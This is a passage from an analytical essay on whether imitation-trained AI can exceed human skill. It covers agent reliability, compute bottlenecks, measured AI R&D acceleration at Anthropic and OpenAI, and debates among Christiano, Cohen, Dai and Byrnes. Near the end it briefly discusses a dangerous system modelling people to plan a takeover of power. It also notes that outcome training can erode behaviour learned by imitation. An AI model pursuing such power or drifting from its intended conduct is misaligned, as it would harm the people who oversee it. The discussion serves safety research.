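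That result is far better than it would have been if every task had been equally hard. With a 61% chance of success on each attempt at every task, GPT-4o would have passed all eight attempts on only 2% of the tasks. It must have been nearly certain to succeed on some tasks and quite likely to fail on others. METR saw the same pattern in GPT-5, which succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. With a 50% chance on every task, it would have done so on only one in 64.

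An agent that always fails at the same tasks is fairly easy to manage, because a company can give those tasks to a person. Tasks it completes only some of the time are harder to manage, because one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

More skill doesn't automatically make a model steadier. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 14 models on two sets of tasks. They checked whether an agent did the same thing each time, whether it coped with small changes to the task, and whether its confidence matched its results. The models had become much more capable but only slightly more reliable. They date from early 2026 or before, so newer models may well be steadier.

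It is hard to say whether people would do better, because a person who repeats a task remembers the first attempt, though the developers whose estimates for the same job differed by 71% had time to forget their first one. An agent can start from scratch each time, so researchers can measure its inconsistency much more precisely than a person's, which probably makes agents look worse by comparison.

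Longer reasoning seems to make models less steady in one respect. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's errors into two parts:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. If a legal claim is worth $100,000, a model that always answers $120,000 has an incoherence of zero. A model that answers $80,000 half the time and $120,000 the other half is also off by $20,000 every time, but its incoherence is 100%. They found that the longer frontier models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors became. In several of their experiments, larger models were also more incoherent than smaller ones.

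Running many copies of a model and averaging their answers reduces errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that every copy shares. If the correct figure is $100,000, averaging corrects a model that alternates between $80,000 and $120,000 but not one that always gives $120,000. Long jobs rarely end in a number that can be averaged, and if an agent deletes the wrong files on one run, better results on other runs don't restore them.

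### One mistake leads to another

A long job is itself a kind of repeated trial, since every step has to go right. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, and the mistakes are independent, the share of 100-step runs without any mistake is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

To finish 99% of such runs without a mistake, it would need to cut its error rate to about one step in 10,000.

METR's time horizons can be read in a similar way. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Suppose that the chance of failing is the same in every minute of human-equivalent work and that the agent never recovers from a failure. The length of task it could complete 99% of the time would then be

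$$12 \text{ hours} \times \frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5} \approx 10 \text{ minutes.}$$

The real figure could be quite different, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Still, a user who needs near-certainty should expect much less from an agent than its headline horizon suggests.

A pure imitator can do worse than this, because one mistake can make the next more likely. A program might learn to drive by copying a careful driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. Sooner or later the program drifts a little to the right. The driver never did, so the program has no examples of how to steer back, and it may drift further and end up in a ditch. This can happen even if the program copies the driver almost perfectly in every situation the driver met.

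Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can be in a 2010 paper on imitation learning. Let $\varepsilon$ be the imitator's chance of a mistake at each step, as long as it is in situations like those its teacher met, and let $T$ be the number of steps. In the worst case, a first mistake at step $t$ spoils that step and every later one, which is $T-t+1$ steps in all. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

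$$\varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T+1)}{2},$$

so while mistakes are still rare, doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples them. With a mistake rate of one step in a thousand, the expected numbers are:

| Steps in the run | Imitator that recovers at once | Imitator that never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 |

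The two imitators in the table copy their teacher equally well. They differ only in what they do after a mistake, and a flawless teacher never shows them what to do then.

A year later, Ross and Bagnell published a remedy with Geoffrey Gordon. The imitator drives, the expert says what they would have done at each point, and the developers add those answers to the training examples. After a few rounds, the examples show how to get away from the edge of the road. Total error then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run, provided that an expert could recover from the imitator's mistakes fairly easily. The method needs an expert who will keep answering questions, so recordings alone are no longer enough. Cohen's plan, which records people's responses and then freezes the policy, would need something like it before anyone could trust the imitations with long projects.

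Language models can learn to recover from errors more easily than the driving program could, because people write about their mistakes. The training text contains corrections, bug reports and apologies, so a model has seen many examples of people noticing and fixing errors. Outcome training also helps, since an agent that practises whole tasks makes its own mistakes and scores better if it recovers from them. Because current agents have had this training, their steadiness isn't good evidence of how steady a pure imitator would be.

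Checks along the way can also stop mistakes from spreading. Suppose an agent errs in 1% of its steps, but a test catches nine out of ten errors and the agent redoes any step that fails. Only about one step in a thousand then leaves an error, and the share of 100-step runs with no errors rises from 37% to about 90%. Claude's agents could work on Fermat's Last Theorem for 11 days because a program checked every proof, so a false result could not become the basis for the next one. Few jobs have such a good test. An agent negotiating a lease, for example, may learn only months later that it made a bad concession on the second day.

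### The same mistake everywhere

A perfectly consistent system can still be wrong. Goldberg quotes a warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if all the judges misunderstand the value of some piece of information, a formula copied from them will misuse it too. Removing the judges' inconsistency does not correct this mistake, and the formula repeats it in every case.

Identical copies of a system repeat the same mistakes wherever people use them. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same system with the same instructions, the chance is one in ten. The employers make the same number of mistakes in total, but they all reject the same people, so an applicant wrongly rejected by one gains nothing by applying to the others.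 A fraudster who finds wording that gets past one copy can also use it on all the others.

Identical copies of a system make the same mistakes, so developers need to correct each mistake only once. They can also test the system on thousands of cases before release, and the results apply to every copy. A court could not test each of its judges that way or retrain them all overnight.

But developers have to notice the mistake first, and human inconsistency makes this easier. Goldberg's 29 psychologists disagreed partly at random, and their average rating had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis. Twenty-nine copies of a typical formula would agree about every patient, so their average would have the same correlation as a single copy, 0.31. A developer could do better by copying only the best psychologist, as Hanson expects employers to do with ems, but Goldberg found no reliable way to identify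 the best one without knowing the diagnoses. Neither agreeing with the group nor keeping closely to a formula was a dependable sign. When two psychologists disagree about a patient, the hospital has a reason to look again. Copies of one formula never disagree, so the hospital may not discover a mistake until it sees what happens to the patients.

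## How far experiments, computing power and institutions limit fast systems

A drug company could give its research to ten thousand tireless AI copies of a good chemist and still wait years to learn whether a drug is safe, because patients have to take it, doctors have to see who recovers, and a regulator has to review the results. Some people expect bottlenecks like these, which faster thinking does not shorten, to hold AI back more than any lack of speed or skill. If they are right, it matters less whether learning by imitating humans limits AI to human-level skill, because a far more skilled system would often have to wait for the same trials.

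Suppose that thinking takes up a share $f$ of a project's time, and that experiments, approvals and deliveries take up the rest. If an AI system thinks $s$ times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes $(1-f)+f/s$ of its old time. The overall speed-up is therefore

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

Suppose a five-year project consists of four years of thinking and one year of waiting, so the fraction spent thinking, $f$, is 80%. At 50 times human speed, the thinking takes 29 days, but the waiting still takes a year. The project runs 4.6 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking could not make it more than 5 times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used similar reasoning in 1967 to warn that adding processors would speed up programs less than people hoped.

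| Share of the work that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 50 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

Unlike speed, skill can reduce the number of experiments a project needs. If a better chemist needed only half as many, the year of waiting would fall to six months, and the speed-up at 50 times human speed would rise from 4.6 to 8.6. So skill still matters when there are bottlenecks, and they may even make it more valuable than speed.

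How long researchers think before each experiment depends on how fast they can think, so a faster system would organize the work differently. Suppose that doing five times as much thinking about each experiment halves the number of experiments the five-year project needs. The total thinking rises from 4 years to 10 at human speed, which a system 50 times faster finishes in about ten weeks. The experiments take six months instead of a year. The project now runs about 7 times faster, exceeding the supposed limit of 5.

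A fast AI system can save time by thinking more only while thought can still replace experiments. If a regulator wants to know how patients are doing after twelve months, the system can't get that answer in six months, however well it plans.

### Drug trials and the returns to intelligence

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society more than advances in AI capabilities will. But they also call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They object that people who take the technology seriously tend to ignore bottlenecks, and that those who notice the bottlenecks often want to protect existing institutions from change.

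Medicine is their main example. Optimists say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. Sceptics answer that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept the sceptics' point but think the discussion should go on to ask whether simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. On this view, people can reduce the $1-f$ in the formula, but mostly through politics and administration, where faster drug discovery doesn't help.

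Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) reaches a much more optimistic conclusion from a similar list of obstacles. Amodei asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale, and lists five things that can limit the benefit: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints from people and their laws, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for instance, are short of data from accelerators, so a smarter physicist might not get much further. But Amodei expects intelligent systems to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with faster ones on cells.

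The returns to intelligence differ by field. Amodei thinks they are high in biology, where a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, made a lot of later work possible. Such discoveries might come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. He therefore expects his "country of geniuses" to bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is less confident about economic growth in poor countries, where corruption and human choices get in the way, and sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace.

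By the formula, biology can progress ten times faster only if unavoidable waiting takes up less than a tenth of the time that progress takes now. Some projects are far from meeting that condition. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the US regulator authorized the vaccine in December. Thinking 50 times faster would have saved about two days out of eleven months. But eleven months was very quick for a vaccine, because governments paid for factories in advance and companies overlapped steps that they normally take one after another. Kapoor and colleagues can cite this as an achievement of reform, while Amodei can cite it as evidence that the usual delay was avoidable.

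Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that private research and development accounts for only about 10% of productivity growth, while 50% comes from giving workers more equipment and other capital. A large population of AI workers could therefore do more for the economy by taking ordinary jobs than by doing research, as Hanson also expected of his ems.

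### Why AI research is the main test

AI research should be one of the easiest sciences to speed up, because most of its experiments run on computers and none need patients. It also matters most to the argument about skill, because a human-level workforce that built a better AI system would no longer be limited to human-level skill. Human-level skill is clearly enough to do this eventually, since people built every AI system until recently. It is unclear how much sooner a large, fast workforce would do it.

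AI 2027 builds its scenario around a large workforce of fast AI agents. Its first milestone is the "superhuman coder", defined mostly by speed and number. A company reaches this milestone when 5% of its computing power can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent finishes the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The agents must be able to do any coding job that engineer could do, but they don't have to decide which experiments are worth running.

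Thirty times as many workers, each working 30 times as fast, would provide 900 times the engineering labour. Yet the forecasters estimated that a superhuman coder would speed up AI research only about fivefold. They estimated a speedup of about 25 times for their next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best people at choosing experiments. They clearly expected bottlenecks, and thought that research judgement would relieve some of them.

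### Three companies with the same chips

In 2025 Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, tried to show that such speed-ups are plausible by asking readers to imagine slowing a laboratory down. The three imaginary companies have very different amounts of labour, but each can do the same total amount of computing:

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
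|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| AI chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The automated company is the normal company with its human staff replaced by AI workers. These workers think 50 times faster than people, so a calendar year feels like 50 years to them and the chips seem 50 times slower. They are also as good as the world's hundred best researchers, because the company can copy any worker it chooses.

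Most people would expect the slow company to achieve very little, because 800 people can't think of enough good uses for its enormous number of chips in a week. If they are right, labour and time must matter a great deal even when total computing stays the same. Greenblatt and Lifland conclude that the automated company should get correspondingly more done than the normal one. A reader who expects the automated company to gain little should also expect the slow company to do almost as well as the normal one.

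Some readers thought the slow company was failing for reasons irrelevant to the comparison. One pointed out that a developer can't finish a training run 50 times sooner by using 50 times as many chips, because the chips spend more and more of their time exchanging data. The slow company would therefore waste most of its hardware, a problem the automated company doesn't have. That reader still expected the automated company to get much more done. Another pointed out that laboratories have adapted to their present mix of people and chips, so any sudden change would hurt at first. The change would hurt the automated company too, though its workers would have decades of their own time to adapt.

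A third argument, from history, was that chips and people do not have to come in fixed proportions. Researchers in 2025 had over ten million times as much computing power as those who trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, in 2012. If the proportions were fixed, this increase should have made either chips or people nearly useless, and it didn't. The reply was that leading models had grown as well. Each experiment on a model near the frontier now needed far more computing power, so a laboratory with ten million times as much could not run ten million times as many of them.

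### Can researchers replace chips?

Economists describe this kind of disagreement with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily a producer can replace one input with another. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a laboratory will raise its ratio of chips to researchers by $\sigma$%. When $\sigma$ is large, researchers and chips are substitutes, as trains and planes are for a traveller. When it is near zero, they are complements, like cars and drivers, and more of one is useless without more of the other.

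A common formula for research output is

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho},$$

where $K$ is the computing power for experiments and $L$ is labour. Start with both at 1 and let only labour grow. If $\rho$ is negative, the term $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero, and output can never exceed $(1/2)^{1/\rho}$. (At $\rho=-1$, this becomes the speed-up formula for a project that is half thinking.)

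| $\sigma$ | $\rho$ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2.6 | 0.62 | 4.6 | About 330 | None |

The answers differ by less than a factor of three with ten times the labour, but by a factor of more than 150 with a thousand times the labour. A laboratory could therefore see substantial gains from its first AI workers and still be close to a limit.

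*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an objection based on American manufacturing, where economists have estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, $\sigma$, is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, AI software could never improve more than about 6 times faster, however many workers a company had. But manufacturing is a questionable guide to AI research, and the limit is sensitive to $\rho$, which equals $1 - 1/\sigma$. Changing $\rho$ from −0.4 to −0.2 raises the limit from about 6 to 32.

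The same formula weakens the slow-company argument, because cutting labour can slow progress far more than raising it by the same factor speeds progress up. The slow company has a fifth of the normal company's workers at a fiftieth of the speed, so it has 250 times less labour. If $\rho$ is −0.4, it progresses about 57 times more slowly than the normal company. The automated company has 250 times more labour than the normal one but progresses only about 4.4 times faster. A reader can therefore agree that the slow company would be hopeless and still expect the automated one to be fairly disappointing.

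Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected figures on staff, wages and computing for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They then used two methods to check how the companies' mix of people and chips changed with prices, and the two methods gave opposite answers.

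Counting all the computing power used for research gave an estimate of about 2.6 for $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. Computing had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies studied had bought far more of it per researcher, as they would if the two were good substitutes. If this estimate is right, a company with plenty of AI workers could make progress without getting any more chips.

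Whitfill and Wu then counted frontier experiments by dividing each company's research computing by the amount needed to train a leading model at the time. By this measure, experiments per researcher had not kept rising, because the models had grown along with the budgets. Frontier experiments had become more expensive, and the companies had paid the higher price instead of replacing experiments with people. This time they estimated $\sigma$ at about zero, which would mean that extra workers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

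The right answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. If techniques that work on a small model nearly always work on a large one, a fast workforce can run thousands of cheap tests, and all the computing power is useful for research. If many techniques fail at full size, only the large tests are reliable, and a company can afford few of those. Data from four companies over ten years can't settle the question, especially as none of them ever had anything near a thousandfold increase in labour without a matching increase in chips.

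Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has estimated what would happen if AI took over all the work of improving AI software while the stock of chips stayed the same. The outcome depends heavily on $r$, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. If $r$ is 1.2, a doubling of effort makes software $2^{1.2} \approx 2.3$ times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, so the next doubling of effort takes less time and progress keeps accelerating. If $r$ is 0.8, the chips can run only 1.7 times as many, and progress slows down.

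Forethought's central estimate is about 1.2, but its range of 0.4 to 3.6 leaves both outcomes possible. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put the chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into one at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at only 20%. Even the slower outcome would probably be enough for a human-level AI workforce to produce successors better than itself, since it would only need to avoid bottlenecks long enough to build one better system.

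### What the laboratories measured in 2026

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

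The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. One explanation is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

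METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop the trend. Outsiders can't check this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

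If overall progress has doubled, the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling in three steps:

- A model's abilities depend on better software as well as on training computation. Training computation didn't speed up, so software must have improved 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
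- Better software needs both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and $\sigma$ is 1, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown 4 to 9 times as productive.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for this, labour might now have to be about 10 times as productive.

Anthropic staff using the best internal model gave METR a similar number, estimating that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Cotra describes a tenfold gain as having ten days of working time for every calendar day, which is more useful than having ten times the staff because nobody has to coordinate.

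Her second step assumes that adding labour can always speed up progress further. If $\sigma$ were 0.71, as in manufacturing, tripling the pace of software progress would take about 22 times the labour instead of 9, and after that, no amount of extra labour could double the pace again. The measured acceleration is therefore consistent with either a nearby limit or no limit.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suspects that chips deserve more of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but researchers also use chips for experiments. If AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had every reason to give them more experiments to run. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

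$$L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}.$$

If the computing power for experiments stays fixed, doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times the labour. If it grows along with labour, doubling both is enough, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. That would cut METR's figure for AI's share from 80% to about 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share at under half, but he infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, and a company that is short of chips can't always act on them.

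Gains on single jobs are far larger than the overall figure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* reports that Claude got one of Anthropic's models running on a new kind of chip in about three days. Anthropic told investors that such work used to take dozens of engineers 6 to 12 months. That makes the job at least 60 times faster, although the three days covered only part of what the model does. If half of a laboratory's work sped up 60-fold and the rest not at all, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast.

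Code is a better guide to whether people have reorganized their work. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on code, and each project still needs the same amount of code and other work. Even if coding now took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects, and so would write only twice as much code. The mix of code and other work must therefore have changed, as the reply to the simple formula predicts. The change may have little value, since agents often write longer programs than necessary and engineers now ask for things they would never have bothered to write. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

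Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). If Claude did that share instantly and gave no help with the rest, progress would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Most of the gain in a true doubling would therefore have to come from people using Claude as an assistant. Mowshowitz believes the pace at Anthropic is ahead of AI 2027's scenario, while Naam finds that the length of task agents can complete alone at OpenAI is growing much more slowly than the scenario projected. The gains from using AI as an assistant may explain how both could be right.

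OpenAI warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks. Its own figures support this. By October the typical researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent shifts a day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). But OpenAI's version of the capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year in Epoch AI's own estimate, which starts in late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives both rates. The comparison is limited because the two periods overlap and much of the extra agent time is too recent to have produced a new model.

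The same Russian report describes a survey that comes close to measuring substitution directly. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of the people on their team, or 30% of its computing power. A team that would be equally happy to lose 40% of its members or its agents is treating the agents as if they made each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. This is far below the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The staff may be bad at answering one or both of these questions, but they seem slightly more willing to give up colleagues than computing power.

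People are still a bottleneck in AI research. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra. They also credited people with most of the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra, though the coding agent Codex contributed some insights. They complained that agents lack research taste and produce work that needs close review. Kapoor and colleagues had agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. However, one OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

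To remove this bottleneck, an imitator would need only the judgement of the good researchers it had learned from. OpenAI's staff say their agents still lack that judgement, but an imitator that had it could apply it around the clock to every experiment in the company. The imitators would also need chips to run on. If they shared a fixed stock with the experiments, and Greenblatt's formula held, the company would do best to use 55% of its chips to run the imitators and 45% to test their ideas.

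## Whether imitators can compete with systems trained on results

A company that used only imitators could beat human competitors on speed, number of copies, breadth and consistency. It would have none of these advantages over a rival that trained its AI systems on results, because the rival could run just as many copies just as fast. Suppose the two companies own the same number of chips and look for solutions that a program can check. If the first company's system succeeds in 1% of its attempts and the rival's in 5%, the rival finds about five times as many solutions for the same money, so it can charge less or buy more chips.

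A ceiling on imitators' skill would matter even to somebody who thinks human-level work is good enough for nearly every purpose, because companies that chose imitation because it seemed safer would tend to lose customers and investors to companies that didn't. To avoid this, their imitators would have to become about as skilled as the rival systems, at about the same cost.

### Copying a person who has help

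Christiano's answer in the mid-2010s was to have the system imitate a person who can call on earlier copies of the system. His essay on Arbital uses chess as an example. A person demonstrating good moves might want one assistant that evaluates positions and another that points out what matters in them. The person would also demonstrate how to do those jobs, with whatever help was available at the time.

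The same arrangement could teach a robot. People are bad at steering robots by remote control, so in Christiano's *Against mimicry* one AI system handles the basic motions while a person decides how to combine them. A second system then learns to copy the person's decisions. Christiano wrote in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that safety researchers had mostly ignored copying because it seemed unable to exceed human level. He thought demonstrators with AI help could far exceed it. He suspected that the method could make full use of whatever abilities AI had, but called this a big open question.

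In chess, assisted imitation can amount to training on outcomes. An assistant could learn to evaluate positions by looking a move ahead and correcting its earlier estimate, while the person only passed the numbers along. This is Q-learning, a standard kind of reinforcement learning, with what Christiano called "a gratuitous human in the loop". He found it partly reassuring because it means that assisted imitation can match reinforcement learning in principle. But producing the training data takes far more human time. If a program needed fifty million practice games, a person who spent ten seconds on each would work for 16 years without sleep. A developer would have to show that the person adds enough to justify that time, or find a way to ask for help only rarely.

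Christiano expected more and more tasks to lack a clear measure of success, and the person would have something to add on those tasks. A rival can train a chess program by counting wins but has no similar measure for a research plan or a company's strategy.

### Tasks a machine can do but not copy

The machine still has to copy the result, however much help the demonstrator has. *Against mimicry* discusses a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. A machine may be unable to copy a person even at a task it could do in its own way, because people and machines have such different abilities.

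Suppose a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but only slowly, in ten seconds. It can knock them over exactly as the person does. Let $p(x)$ be how often the person does $x$ and $q(x)$ how often the robot does. A common measure of how far the robot's behaviour is from the person's is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

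$$\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

If the robot knocks the pile over every time, this comes to $\ln(1/0.05) \approx 3.0$. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, the answer is infinite, because the person never does that. So the best available imitation is to fail every time. Reversing $p$ and $q$ doesn't help, because the person's quick successes then make the answer infinite whatever the robot does. The user wants a slow success, but the demonstrations don't contain one.

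Christiano gives a similar example from a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI player can't learn to do. A program that tries to tell the two apart learns that anyone who collects a star is human. The AI player, which is rewarded for fooling that program, may spend its time trying to collect stars and score very few points, even if it could have scored as many as the human by other means. One solution is for the human to find out which rule the program uses and stop collecting stars. This works only if the human can play well in a way the AI player can copy, and it may again require help from AI assistants.

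Christiano thought the most obvious response was to go back to maximizing a score. The score could depend on the outcome, or on a person's rating of how well the machine's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Either way, the developer would be using the kind of training that imitation was meant to avoid.

Language models have less trouble than the robot, because they can type any word a person can. But they have a similar problem when they lack a fact. People who name the author of an obscure book in writing usually know who it was. A model that doesn't know can copy their confident tone but not their knowledge. A user would want the model to say it isn't sure, but that answer is rare in the text it learned from. Christiano thought the main problem with imitation was that copying a person is often harder than reaching the goal some other way. He didn't expect this to become much worse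 as AI improved.

### How much of a person the imitator has to learn

In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a related problem with Cohen's plan to use imitations of people to prevent dangerous AI. The imitations would have to be ready before somebody else built the dangerous system. Dai thought they would come later, because a program that predicts people has to learn a great deal that is irrelevant to the task. It has no way to distinguish the details that matter, so it also has to learn people's typical mistakes and the memories a picture happens to bring back. A system trained on results learns about people only as far as this helps it succeed. Dai suspected that this was why such systems had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitators did.

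Cohen replied that an imitator has to predict only a few people at a computer, in the situations they meet. A system trying to take over the world would have to model much more of it, including how people would react to plans it never carried out. Cohen expected a slightly inaccurate imitator to get people's quirks wrong first, because the task explains most of what they do, and thought those errors would be harmless. In the games, an AI player that practises against copies of itself has an accurate model of its opponents without having to learn one. Cohen agreed, though, that outcome training needs much less data than imitation for chess, and somewhat less for driving a car.

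Cohen and Dai disagreed about how long each system would take to train. Let $h$ be the training needed to predict people well and $d$ the extra training needed to turn that knowledge into a plan for taking power. The imitator is ready after $h$ and the dangerous system after $h+d$. Cohen believed that $d$ was much smaller than $h$, so the two would take about equally long and a careful team with a modest lead could finish the imitator first. Dai accepted for the sake of argument that the dangerous system would need to understand human strategy, but not that it would need an accurate model of human values. If $h$ is 100 months and $d$ is 5, the careful team wins by five months with equal resources. But if the dangerous system needs to know only half as much about people, it is ready after 55 months, and the careful team has to train almost twice as fast to win.

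Later events support Cohen on one point. Language models acquired their broad abilities by predicting human text, and no developer had built anything as general by training on results alone. But if $d$ is small, a good imitator also provides most of what is needed to build a rival trained on results. With comparatively little further work, developers turned models that predicted people well into systems trained on results.

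Another AI safety researcher has suggested that copying people may even be easier, because a learning program might represent one human mind long before it could represent the whole world. The world could then reach an "imitation plateau", a period in which human-level AI does a large share of all jobs but hardly improves. One reader thought the plateau would be short if imitators were cheap to run, because fast copies would soon speed up AI research. The researcher agreed that it might be short, but thought research could need much longer trains of thought than an imitator can learn from the available data.

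### Going on where the demonstrators stopped

Byrnes used a thought experiment to make the question about long trains of thought precise. In it, AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, learns by playing against itself until its rating reaches 2500, about grandmaster level, and researchers save a copy at every stage. They train a language model on this entire history of improvement, then freeze the model and ask it to continue the history up to 3500. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 3500 would score about 99.7% against one rated 2500. Byrnes was very confident that the model couldn't reach 3500.

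In Byrnes's analogy, the saved copies represent the record of human knowledge. In 1900 people had no idea how to design nanotechnology, and by 2025 they were only somewhat confused about it. An imitator of those people would have to continue that progress until it understood the subject clearly. AlphaZero improves by playing millions of games and adjusting its network afterwards, whereas a frozen imitator's network does not change.

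Byrnes had criticised an alignment proposal, and its author first replied that copying AlphaZero is easy, because AlphaZero needs its elaborate training only to start from nothing. Byrnes agreed that a single saved copy is easy to imitate, but a saved copy doesn't improve. The author then said that a future imitator could reach 3500 if it had the same chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero. Someone else suggested that a language model might do this for Go by writing out a position with an estimated value for each of the 361 points, looking at likely replies, correcting the estimates and then adjusting its own network to match. Byrnes didn't object to the design, but how such a model turns out depends on what its practice rewards.

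His example is the video game Pac-Man. A program that learns from players who are kind to the ghosts will soon stop being kind if its developers then let it practise for points. The proposal's author replied that people learn too, so a faithful enough imitation of a person would learn as that person does, without a second goal. This would solve the problem, but nobody has built such an imitator, and a company that can add outcome training today has little reason to wait for one. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that today's language models get their competence largely from imitation, which also makes it easy to get helpful and honest behaviour from them, but that future AI will get its competence from reinforcement learning.

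### Predicting people is harder than being one

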